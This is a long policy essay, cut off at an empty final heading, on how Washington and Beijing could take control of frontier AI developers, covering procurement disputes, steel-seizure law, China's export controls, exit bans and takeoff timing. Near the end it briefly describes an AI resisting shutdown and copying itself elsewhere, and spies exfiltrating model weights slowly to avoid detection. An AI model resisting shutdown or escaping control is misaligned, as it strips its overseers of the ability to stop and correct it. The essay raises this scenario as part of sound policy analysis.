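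The D.C. Circuit ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably take the case. He noted that the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

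If the ruling survives, it will give officials a strong bargaining tool against any American supplier whose conditions they dislike, but not the power to run that supplier.

### Compelling a company to supply its models

Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, might have got the Pentagon what it wanted. The Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Wilfully refusing is a crime with a maximum sentence of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Act also protects a company from lawsuits by other customers if a compulsory order forces it to break their contracts.

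It is doubtful whether the government could have used the Act to remove Anthropic's restrictions. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms. Anthropic could have argued that the two restrictions were among its regular terms and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude.

The government could reasonably have replied that it wanted exactly the same product under different terms. Lin found that the Pentagon's usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it on military systems. That reply would be weaker if Anthropic's training made the model itself refuse a task, because removing those refusals could require training a new model. Compelling a company to design a new product is a much bigger step than compelling it to sell an existing one.

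The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which might allow him to direct scarce computing capacity to a government project. President Biden used the Act in an October 2023 executive order to make AI developers report on their most powerful models and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Under these powers, the company's managers would keep operating control and could sell to other customers once they had filled the government's orders. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953.

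### The steel seizure of 1952

The main legal barrier to a takeover by presidential order is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a 1952 Supreme Court decision. During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union planned to strike at 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. President Harry Truman feared that a strike would cut off supplies of weapons and ammunition. About an hour and a half before the deadline, he announced that he had ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills.

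The takeover was immediate but changed little at the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. This gave the government operating control but not ownership.

The steel companies went to court that night. On 9 April a judge refused to block the seizure, but a second judge, David Pine, ruled against the government on 29 April. An appeals court suspended his ruling the next day. The Supreme Court heard arguments on 12 and 13 May and ruled six to three on 2 June that the seizure was unlawful. Truman returned the mills that day, and the steelworkers went on strike.

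The case took 55 days from seizure to final judgment, which is very fast for litigation on this scale and less than a third of the time a German court needed for Rosneft. The companies had an order to challenge and sued in their own names, so they avoided the dispute over standing that defeated AIG's shareholders. Still, Truman held the mills for nearly eight weeks without lawful authority.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. No law allowed this seizure, and Congress had decided not to give presidents a similar power when it debated labour disputes in 1947. Black also rejected Truman's argument that he could act as commander-in-chief, because he thought that role did not let a president take over private property at home to keep factories running.

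Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence on later cases. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised an action and weakest when Congress had opposed it. When Congress had said nothing, the president's power was uncertain, and the outcome could depend on events and how urgent they were.

A president who seized an AI developer would probably claim to be in that grey area, because Congress has never voted on such a seizure. The developer could answer that Congress has authorised takeovers of failing banks and mortgage companies. Congress also let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act lapse. The developer could argue from this record that Congress has chosen to limit takeovers to particular cases that don't include AI companies.

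The developer would have the better argument under the 1952 decision. But three justices sided with Truman, and judges today might be more lenient toward the government if officials showed that an AI system posed an immediate danger to many lives. The D.C. Circuit's reluctance to interfere with the Pentagon during a war also suggests that courts might defer, though that case was about whom the government buys from.

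Anthropic invoked *Youngstown* in 2026, arguing that Trump had no authority from Congress or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin accepted most of the company's other claims but rejected this one because Anthropic had not shown that the order clearly exceeded the president's constitutional powers. *Youngstown* therefore seems to protect a company better against seizure than against a government boycott.

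### Seizing a plant under the 1948 law

A president might avoid the *Youngstown* problem with section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force. It lets him place compulsory orders for goods that Congress has authorised the government to buy for the armed forces. If a company refuses, he can take immediate possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and have a government agency run it. The government must pay fair compensation.

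This law comes closest, of those discussed here, to a standing power to take over an AI developer. A president could order a model for military use and, if the developer refused, seize its facilities. The president would not need to show that the company was insolvent or had broken any other law.

But the section was written for factories and fits AI poorly. It covers "articles or materials", and a court might decide that access to a model is a service rather than either of these. The president also could not use it simply to stop dangerous research, because it applies only after a company has refused a valid order.

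A seizure might gain the government little even if a court allowed it. Developers rent many of the machines that run their models from other companies, which would not have refused any order. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would be more valuable than the offices, but it is unclear whether they count as part of a facility. The developer's researchers might also leave.

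### Voluntary agreements

Washington has also tried persuasion. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking leading developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release. The order gave officials an early look at new models but no power to block them.

The Commerce letter came ten days later and may have changed how companies saw the voluntary scheme. On 26 June, at the government's request, another developer released new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It described the arrangement as a short-term step. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its newest products for two weeks has a strong incentive to agree to such a request.

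At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, outside audits and AI security. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* described it as voluntary. Under a voluntary accord, an auditor can find problems and the government can publicise them, but neither can dismiss a chief executive, so the accord is weaker than June's export controls.

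### Buying or accepting shares

The government could become a part-owner if companies agreed. On 4 June, the news outlet NOTUS reported that senior officials had held preliminary talks with major AI companies about the companies voluntarily giving shares to the government, according to Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. The returns might have paid for a dividend to American households. Anthropic was reportedly not involved.

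OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been promoting the idea since 2025. OpenAI later discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, worth nearly $43 billion at its $852 billion valuation, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Altman wanted competitors to put the same share into a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. Such a fund would probably require an act of Congress. When TIME later asked Trump about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might".

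The administration had already made several deals of this kind:

- It agreed in August 2025 to buy nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, but took no board seats.
- The Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, which made it the largest shareholder with an effective stake of 15 per cent.
- At U.S. Steel, the government obtained a "golden share", which lets it veto plant closures and other major decisions without owning ordinary equity.

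The size of the government's stake is therefore a poor guide to its power. The government is Intel's largest shareholder but has no seat on the board, while it owns no equity in U.S. Steel but can block important decisions there. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would not let officials appoint managers unless the company also agreed to that.

A negotiated deal could in principle give the government full operating control. A developer's directors could let officials choose the chief executive, as AIG's did, in return for money, computing power or protection from competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic were attracting investors easily in 2026, so they had little reason to accept such terms. They might accept them if an accident made them fear criminal charges or huge damages claims, or if the government threatened to keep their models off the market indefinitely.

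### A takeover law from Congress

Congress could solve the *Youngstown* problem by passing a law like the one it passed for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. Such a law would give the government operating control as soon as an official signed an order. If it were in place before a crisis, Washington could act about as quickly as Chinese financial regulators do.

Passing the law during a crisis would take longer. Even the 2008 bank bailout took about two weeks. The TikTok law of 2024, which required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, took 50 days from its introduction to the president's signature. That was quick for a contested bill, and the law only forced a sale. A law to take over an American AI company would face stronger opposition, especially from members of Congress who did not trust the president to use it.

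Compensation would also be a serious problem, because the American constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, normally at market value. A thriving AI developer would not need rescuing, so its owners, unlike AIG's, could claim the full value of their shares. Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public on 19 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker.

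Temporary control would cost the government much less than taking ownership, because the owners would keep their shares. However, after the government seized coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that it had to compensate a mining company for losses during the seizure. An AI developer could claim compensation for customers and staff it lost under government management, and those losses might be very large.

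A law could reduce what the government has to pay by giving officials narrower powers, such as the right to approve training runs or put inspectors inside a company. Those powers might be enough if the government mainly wanted to prevent a dangerous release, but it would need broader ones to direct the research itself.

### Should the government own AI companies?

Supporters of public ownership mostly argue that ordinary people should share in the profits. If AI replaces many workers, the gains may go largely to investors while the public bears the costs. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth (Thubron, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). The proposal also suits OpenAI, since a government that owns part of a company has a reason to want it to succeed.

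Others care more about control than money. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that the August decision in Anthropic's favour gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. He was defending the supply-chain designation, not proposing nationalisation. But if the country comes to depend on a few AI systems, his concern could support a case for owning one of the companies that make them, because the public can vote out a government but not a company's chief executive.

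One objection is that the government would be both shareholder and regulator. Officials might hesitate to delay a risky model if doing so would reduce the value of the public's shares. They might also favour companies the government part-owned when awarding contracts or restricting competitors.

The Anthropic dispute illustrates the conflict. On 20 November, the day after the company's stock-market debut, Emil Michael said on television that it was still a supply-chain risk. The shares had already fallen from a high of $115.10 to $97.17 on the first day and were trading at around $87 that morning, so his remarks cannot explain the whole drop. But Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained about the timing. A government that owned Anthropic shares would have had a financial reason to keep Michael quiet, whether or not he was right about the risk.

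Political abuse is another danger. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, and they had to misuse a procurement law to do it. An administration with operating control could replace the chief executive and remove safeguards against mass surveillance without negotiating. Supporters can reply that private executives abuse their power too, and that Congress could write limits into any ownership law, though those limits would matter only if courts enforced them quickly enough.

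The case for small government stakes like the one OpenAI discussed is weaker than the case for ownership in general. Small stakes would bring in some money but give the government little or no control over safety, and it would still have a conflict of interest as a regulator. A broad fund holding shares in many companies would reduce that conflict, because no single company's profits would matter as much. If the government mainly wanted to control a dangerous system, temporary operating control under a clear law would make more sense than shares.

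## How Beijing could take charge of a frontier AI developer

The Chinese government has no known peacetime power to take over an AI company the way it took over Anbang. Regulators took over Anbang under financial law, and no similar law lets officials replace the board of a software company.

The government could stop a developer from launching a model, selling itself to foreign buyers or sending its staff abroad. To run the company, it would need a mobilisation order or a new law, unless the owners gave in. The table lists the main measures, most of which are vetoes or forms of pressure.

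| Measure | What the state gains | Operating control? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity or data review | A veto over new users or downloads | No | DiDi, 2021 |
| Model registration | A veto over public launches in China | No | In force since 2023 |
| Export controls | A veto over foreign access | No | Draft, October 2026 |
| Investment review | A veto over foreign owners | No | Manus, 2026 |
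| Exit bans and detention | Pressure on founders and staff | Not in law, but perhaps in practice | Anbang, Manus |
| Party committee | Information and influence | No | Common in large companies |
| Small state shareholding | Votes, sometimes a board seat | Not by itself | ByteDance, DeepSeek |
| Allocation of computing power | Influence over the size of training runs | No | Limits on buying American chips |
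| Working group | Whatever the company allows | Possibly | HNA, 2020 |
| Mobilisation law | Facilities, and control over whole industries | Probably | No known use on an AI company |

### Stopping a listing or a product

Regulators halted Ant Group's stock-market listing ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Ma, who controlled the payments and lending company, spoke in Shanghai on 24 October 2020. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to start. Ant had planned to raise $37 billion, according to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026), an essay on competition between Chinese AI companies.

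The state never took over Ant, but regulators made it restructure. In January 2023 Ma gave up control, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50 per cent to about 6 per cent.

Ant made loans, so financial regulators already had authority over it. The ride-hailing company DiDi is a closer parallel to an AI developer. It listed in New York on 30 June 2021, and two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, opened a cybersecurity review and barred DiDi from signing up new users. On 4 July the regulator ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app. The company could not resume registrations until January 2023, but its founder continued to run it.

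The same regulator decides which AI models the Chinese public can use. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion. These rules don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally, so officials could not rely on them to stop a developer from using a powerful model in its own research.

The regulator can also use data rules to intervene at AI developers. In September 2026, it was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report summarised by InternetUA.

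### Export controls on AI models

In July 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) linked the idea to officials' growing concern about what Chinese models could do in cyberattacks.

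On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published draft controls on 23 AI technologies. They would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). Other models would need an export licence if they met any one of three tests, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out:

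- Training used at least 10²⁶ calculations. The largest Chinese training runs so far had used about a fifth of that.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights. Four Chinese models had passed this mark.
- The model ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The last test gives officials the most discretion, because the draft does not say whose ranking counts and rankings often disagree.

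When the ministries published the draft, they required companies to start registering exports of these technologies that same day, without waiting for comments. The requirement covers licensing the technology abroad and any deal that puts it under foreign control. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that running a covered model overseas would also count as an export under the full proposal.

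The draft controls would give the commerce ministry a broad veto over foreign business, which it has promised to use lightly. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that technology that is already public would be exempt and many open-source projects would get automatic licences. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) had described an emerging policy of releasing basic models freely, reviewing frontier models and keeping the most sensitive ones in China, and the draft is broadly consistent with that policy.

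### Undoing the sale of Manus

Beijing's clearest use of force against an AI company so far was to make Meta give up Manus. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its parent company started in China in 2022, then rebranded Manus as a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta completed its purchase of Manus on 29 December.

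In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered Meta to undo its acquisition of Manus. Lin describes this as the first time China used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed acquisition. During the investigation, the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*.

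Manus was independent again under its original founders by 3 September, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). The order had taken about four months, and the separation took about four more. This was much slower than the action against DiDi, probably because officials had to reverse a finished deal between two companies based abroad.

Beijing still had power over Manus after the company moved to Singapore. Much of that power probably came from the exit bans, since a Chinese order would be hard to enforce in an American or Singaporean court. Officials vetoed Meta's ownership of Manus, but they are not known to have chosen its managers.

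ChinaTalk thought the October rules would let Beijing stop a similar sale by refusing an export licence. Officials could then act before the deal closed, even if the company had moved abroad.

### Travel limits and detention

The Chinese government has gradually tightened control over AI researchers' foreign travel. In 2025 officials advised leading researchers to avoid the United States, according to the Wall Street Journal. By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad, according to anonymous sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Officials chose whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, rather than just their rank or employer.

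On 15 September, China introduced exit bans for people officials consider a danger to its industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) notes that the rules can apply to engineers, founders and specialists. Later that month, officials told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval to leave the country, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Bloomberg report.

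Losing researchers is one of the main risks of taking over an AI developer, and these limits would help reduce it. Researchers could still resign or join another Chinese company, though, and an exit ban cannot make anyone do good research. The limits may also persuade ambitious engineers to move abroad earlier in their careers, before officials notice them.

In national security cases, Chinese law also lets the police hold a suspect for up to six months at a place they choose, outside the ordinary detention system. Detention does not transfer the suspect's powers to the state, so if a founder controls most of the votes, officials still need his signature to change the board. But a founder in custody would have strong reasons to sign, and his managers might start taking instructions from officials without waiting for him, as Anbang's managers apparently did.

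### State shareholders and Party committees

ByteDance makes Doubao, a popular chatbot. In 2021, a state-backed firm bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A single director can see the company's plans and object to them, but cannot appoint its managers without support from the others.

DeepSeek avoided outside investors until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion* reports that investors had to invest through a partnership run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and that they got no votes and could not sell for five years. The only exception was the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which bought its shares directly and got voting rights. The fund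 could also sell at any time, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*.

The state fund therefore got better terms than Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, but the deal left Liang in control. Lin had written in early June that the state fund would lead the round. Instead, Liang led it himself with about 20 billion yuan. In *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, Jiang (2026) saw the result as strengthening Liang's hold on the company.

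DeepSeek has not disclosed how much of the company the fund owns or whether the fund can veto any decisions. Private companies in China don't have to publish such details. Some of the best public evidence of DeepSeek's value comes from a luggage maker that held a tiny indirect stake and had to tell its own shareholders about it. Its filing implied that DeepSeek was worth about 351 billion yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*.

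In October, DeepSeek was completing a second funding round of about 100 billion yuan, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the largest investors, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions also took part. It is unclear whether those institutions received voting rights. DeepSeek had also hired a bank to prepare a possible listing in Shanghai. Seeking a listing would give regulators the kind of veto they used on Ant's planned listing.

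Communist Party committees also give Beijing a way to influence private companies. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, it has no such formal role and cannot dismiss the chief executive. But it can pass on instructions and report to officials, and a chief executive would be unwise to ignore it.

### Control over computing power

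A developer needs huge numbers of chips to train a frontier model, and American export controls have made the best ones scarce in China. Lin reports that Beijing has added to the shortage by stopping companies from buying some American chips they could legally get, to steer demand towards the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. He also reports that DeepSeek preferred state-backed investors who could offer access to computing centres over those who offered only money.

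Officials could give more computing power to developers that cooperate than to those that don't. Unlike model registration, this would affect a developer's internal research as well as its public products. But it would work slowly, because a developer could keep using the chips it already had.

### Mobilisation, emergencies and consent

The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 offers the clearest legal route to operating control. The legislature's Standing Committee can order a mobilisation if China's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is threatened. In an urgent case, the government and the military leadership can take the necessary measures before reporting to the committee.

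Officials can then requisition private facilities and equipment, and put whole industries, including information networks, under state control. They can also call up men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for work that supports the armed forces. Officials could plausibly combine these powers to take possession of a developer's data centres, direct its work and keep its researchers in their jobs. The state would have to return the property afterwards and compensate the owner.

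The main drawback is that a mobilisation is hard to hide, and other governments might see it as preparation for a war over Taiwan. Beijing would probably not use it just to gain control of one company.

The Emergency Response Law, which China revised in 2024, is easier to use. It lets local and national authorities requisition equipment and premises during disasters, serious accidents and threats to public safety. After a major AI accident, officials might use it to take over a data centre, but the law does not let them replace a company's directors.

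The legislature could also create a power to take over AI companies. Its Standing Committee can act quickly when the leadership wants it to. In February 2020, about a month after the lockdown of Wuhan, the committee took one session to ban the eating of wild land animals and the trade in them for food.

Beijing may not need a new law if it can get the company's consent, as Hainan province did at HNA within ten days. An AI founder who needed chips, approval for a stock-market listing and permission to travel would find it hard to refuse a working group like the one at HNA. This may be the quickest way for the state to gain operating control of a Chinese AI developer in peacetime, but it would depend on the founder giving in.

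### The case for steering before seizure

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) argues that Beijing would try almost everything else before taking over an AI developer. The government can already influence AI companies through licences, data rules, purchasing, computing power and the Party, so it has less need to seize them.

Seizure could also destroy what Beijing wants from these companies. They depend on elite engineers, ties to researchers elsewhere and the freedom to experiment. If a developer lost its best people or had to wait for officials to approve its work, it could fall behind even if the state gave it extra chips.

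The essay sets out five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

- One developer or model becomes indispensable, and the company resists state guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident, such as a cyberattack or large-scale unrest.
- A war or acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
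- American or allied developers reach a dangerous level of capability while China still depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
- Chinese developers use foreign computing centres or foreign investors in ways that Beijing finds unacceptable.

Even then, according to the essay, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing, compulsory government access to models, control over computing power and direct instructions. It would formally nationalise a company only if these measures failed or the company became both central and unmanageable.

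Beijing's actions over the following months fit this prediction well. It drafted export controls, extended its travel limits and took a voting stake in DeepSeek, but is not known to have seized a developer. This is only weak support for the prediction, because some of these policies had begun before the essay appeared. No leading Chinese developer is known to have openly defied the government either, so how Beijing would respond to defiance remains untested.

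The essay also distinguishes steering from seizure mainly by ownership, so some of what it calls steering could give the state operating control. Beijing might well avoid nationalisation for years and still end up running a developer.

### How much damage Beijing accepts

Beijing has repeatedly accepted heavy commercial losses to get its way. It suspended Ant's listing, which would have been the largest share sale in history. In July 2021, it banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which wiped out most of the industry's market value within days. The Manus order gave foreign buyers a reason to avoid companies with Chinese founders.

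The government has also taken risks with AI itself. Travel limits make it harder for Chinese developers to recruit and keep staff. The draft export controls could cover many future models, since Alibaba plans to build some with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times.

These cases weaken the argument that fear of economic damage would deter Beijing. But investors bore most of the losses, and China could manage without Ant's listing or private tutors. A takeover that drove away DeepSeek's researchers could damage a technology the government badly wants. Officials may therefore be more careful with a leading AI developer than they were with Ant.

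The government has also shown some restraint. According to Lin, regulators softened their proposed rules on generative AI in 2023 after pressure from the industry. In February 2025, Liang had a prominent seat at Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs. Officials may have learned from the damage done by the earlier crackdown, though they had tightened control again by spring 2026.

The record therefore supports the essay's prediction that Beijing would use vetoes first, but gives less support to its explanation for this. Officials may have relied on vetoes simply because they worked. If they thought a veto could no longer control a developer, the expected damage might not stop them from going further.

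### Rival provinces and slow decisions

More than 30 provincial-level governments are backing competing AI companies, according to Lin. Each has its own money and preferred companies, and some invest in companies based in other provinces. Anhui's AI plan cites regional competition rather than national security as the reason for its investments. In March 2025, Zhipu, the Beijing developer now known as Z.ai, took money from funds linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu.

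This rivalry could delay a takeover. A province that had spent heavily on a developer might play down the company's problems or lobby to keep it independent. Officials in Beijing would also have to choose which companies to take over. If several were close to the frontier, controlling one would not give the state control over the technology, and the others might quickly hire its staff.

Competition also makes some takeovers less necessary. If one developer refused to help the government, officials could give its chips and contracts to a rival. The essay's first condition, an indispensable company that resists, is less likely to be met while China has several strong developers.

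Provinces probably could not block a takeover that the national leadership had firmly decided on. Lin's evidence is about competition for investment, and no province is known to have protected an AI developer from Beijing. Provincial interests would matter most before the decision, while officials were still arguing about whether the problem was serious.

Beijing's view of AI could add to the delay. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said in *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (Brookings, 2026) that China was "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He meant that its leaders take AI very seriously but care more about using it throughout the economy than about building systems that match humans at every mental task. If he is right, they might be slow to treat a sudden jump in capabilities as an emergency, though Chan did not draw that conclusion himself. But China's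 growing concern about cyberattacks suggests that officials are watching for at least some dangerous capabilities.

### Does the 2025 private economy law protect owners?

China's Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025, includes protections for the property of private companies and their owners. Under the law, the state may expropriate or requisition property only with legal authority, for a public purpose and with fair compensation. Officials who freeze assets in an investigation must separate lawful property from the proceeds of crime, and a company's property from its owner's.

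On paper, these rules would make it harder to repeat what happened to Anbang's private shareholders. They would also give an AI founder grounds to object if officials seized his shares simply because his company had become important.

But the law does little against the measures Beijing is most likely to use, because an exit ban, a refused export licence or a smaller allocation of chips doesn't take away anyone's shares. A mobilisation order would provide the legal authority the law requires. The law also requires private businesses to support the Communist Party's leadership, which would make it awkward for an owner to base a case on defying the Party's instructions.

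Owners would also struggle to enforce the law. It created no special court, so they would face the same obstacles as anyone else who sues Chinese officials. No AI company is known to have used the law to resist the government, and it did not prevent the Manus order or the travel limits.

The law may still influence how officials act. The government wants private investors to keep funding AI, and openly ignoring a year-old promise to protect them would make that harder. The promise of fair compensation also makes nationalisation expensive. According to AsiaOne, by July 2026 DeepSeek was planning to raise money at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan. That is more than eight times what the state-run fund put into Anbang. Beijing could avoid paying such a sum by leaving the shares with their owners and putting its own people in charge.

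## Which government would be faster during a rapid takeoff

The Chinese government would probably take control of a resisting AI developer faster than the US government would, though the US government could stop a public model about as quickly. Officials in both countries would probably take longer to notice the danger and decide to act than to carry out the decision.

In a rapid takeoff, with AI progress many times faster than before, a government might want to stop a model, obtain its weights, replace a developer's managers or keep the developer working at the frontier under state control. The table gives only a rough judgement on each because neither government is known to have taken over a frontier AI developer.

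| Task | Washington | Beijing | Probably faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a model on sale | A day | A day or a few days | About equal |
| Stop a model used only inside the company | No clear power | No specific power, but strong informal pressure | Beijing |
| Obtain the weights | By agreement, or by an untested compulsory order | Pressure on the founder, or mobilisation | Beijing, if the company resists |
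| Replace the managers | Pressure on the directors, or a new law | Pressure on the founder, including detention | Beijing, if the company resists |
| Keep the developer at the frontier | Staff can leave for competitors | Officials can keep staff in the country | Unclear |

### How much a delay would matter

One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months using a stricter 80 per cent success rate.

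If the length doubles every four months, or about 122 days, its growth during a delay is:

growth = 2^(days of delay ÷ 122)

The next table applies this formula to delays from earlier sections, then repeats the calculation with progress ten times faster, which makes the length double about every 12 days. These calculations are not forecasts.

| Delay | Where it comes from | Growth at the current pace | Growth at ten times the pace |
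|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | The June 2026 order to Anthropic | Under 1% | 6% |
| 6 days | AIG, crisis to control | 3% | 1.4-fold |
| 16 days | British Steel, crisis to control | 10% | 2.5-fold |
| 161 days | Northern Rock, crisis to control | 2.5-fold | About 9,600-fold |
| 259 days | Anbang, detention to control | 4.4-fold | About 2.5 million-fold |

A developer keeps working while officials deliberate, so the officials would gain control of a more capable system than the one that had alarmed them. At the current pace, the length of the tasks a model can complete would grow from 16 hours to 40 during a 161-day delay, or from two working days to a working week. If progress were ten times faster, the same growth would take 16 days.

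The largest numbers in the table are not realistic. A 2.5 million-fold increase from 16 hours would mean tasks that take a person about 20,000 working years, and the trend would surely break down long before that. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario meant as a forecast, also predicts that very fast progress will run into diminishing returns. It attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. In the scenario, AI researchers make algorithms improve ten times faster, but overall progress speeds up only about fivefold because computing power still grows at its usual rate. Even at that fivefold speed, a 161-day delay would allow roughly a 100-fold increase in task length.

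By autumn 2026, nobody had shown a sustained acceleration of this size. Epoch AI's index of the best models' capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to its September 2026 update. METR's measure could not show whether such an acceleration had occurred, because it considered results above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks.

### Stopping a model

The American and Chinese governments look about equally fast at stopping a model already on sale. Anthropic withdrew two models on the day of Washington's order, and China's internet regulator stopped DiDi from signing up new users two days after the company's stock-market listing. Washington has also succeeded by asking. At its request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to approved partners, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

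The most dangerous model might never go on sale. In *AI 2027*, the fictional American developer OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house and uses them in research to build their successors. Neither an American export order nor China's registration rules would stop that work.

Officials could instead try to cut off the developer's electricity or rented computers. This would be easier in China, where state-owned companies run most of the grid and a developer is unlikely to get a court order to restore its power. American utilities and cloud companies could ask officials for a legal basis, and the developer could sue. An agreement in advance would save time in either country. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain and the government agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

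The AI system could also resist. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a variant of the same scenario, explores what might happen if an AI whose goals differed from its developer's fought attempts to shut it down. If the AI had already copied itself elsewhere, a quick order to the company would not be enough to stop it. This is speculative, but it is a reason to value early detection as well as fast legal powers.

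### Obtaining the weights

Copying the weights would probably take hours. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal a model of about 3 terabytes in under two hours by taking small pieces from about 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid attention. Officials who had the developer's help would not need to hide the copying.

The U.S. government would take longer to get a developer's help, because the developer could fight a compulsory order in court. A Chinese founder would find it harder to refuse. Some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which officials can download, but in a takeoff officials would want the best unpublished model.

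A former engineer at a frontier developer, writing as jhallard, predicts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a copy of a model obtained under pressure would fall behind the best commercial models within about three months. The copy might also refuse military tasks because of how the company had trained it, and the government would need skilled engineers to change that.

In a takeoff, a model could become outdated even sooner. But if the model could do AI research, the state could use it to develop better ones. China does this with the stolen model in *AI 2027*, although a shortage of chips limits its progress to half OpenBrain's pace.

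The Chinese government might also steal an American model before the US government could legally take control of it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a plan for deeper government involvement in AI, claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, and spies inside a company may still be unable to copy its models' weights. But if the claim is right, the US government would need to secure a developer as well as take charge of it.

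### Replacing the managers

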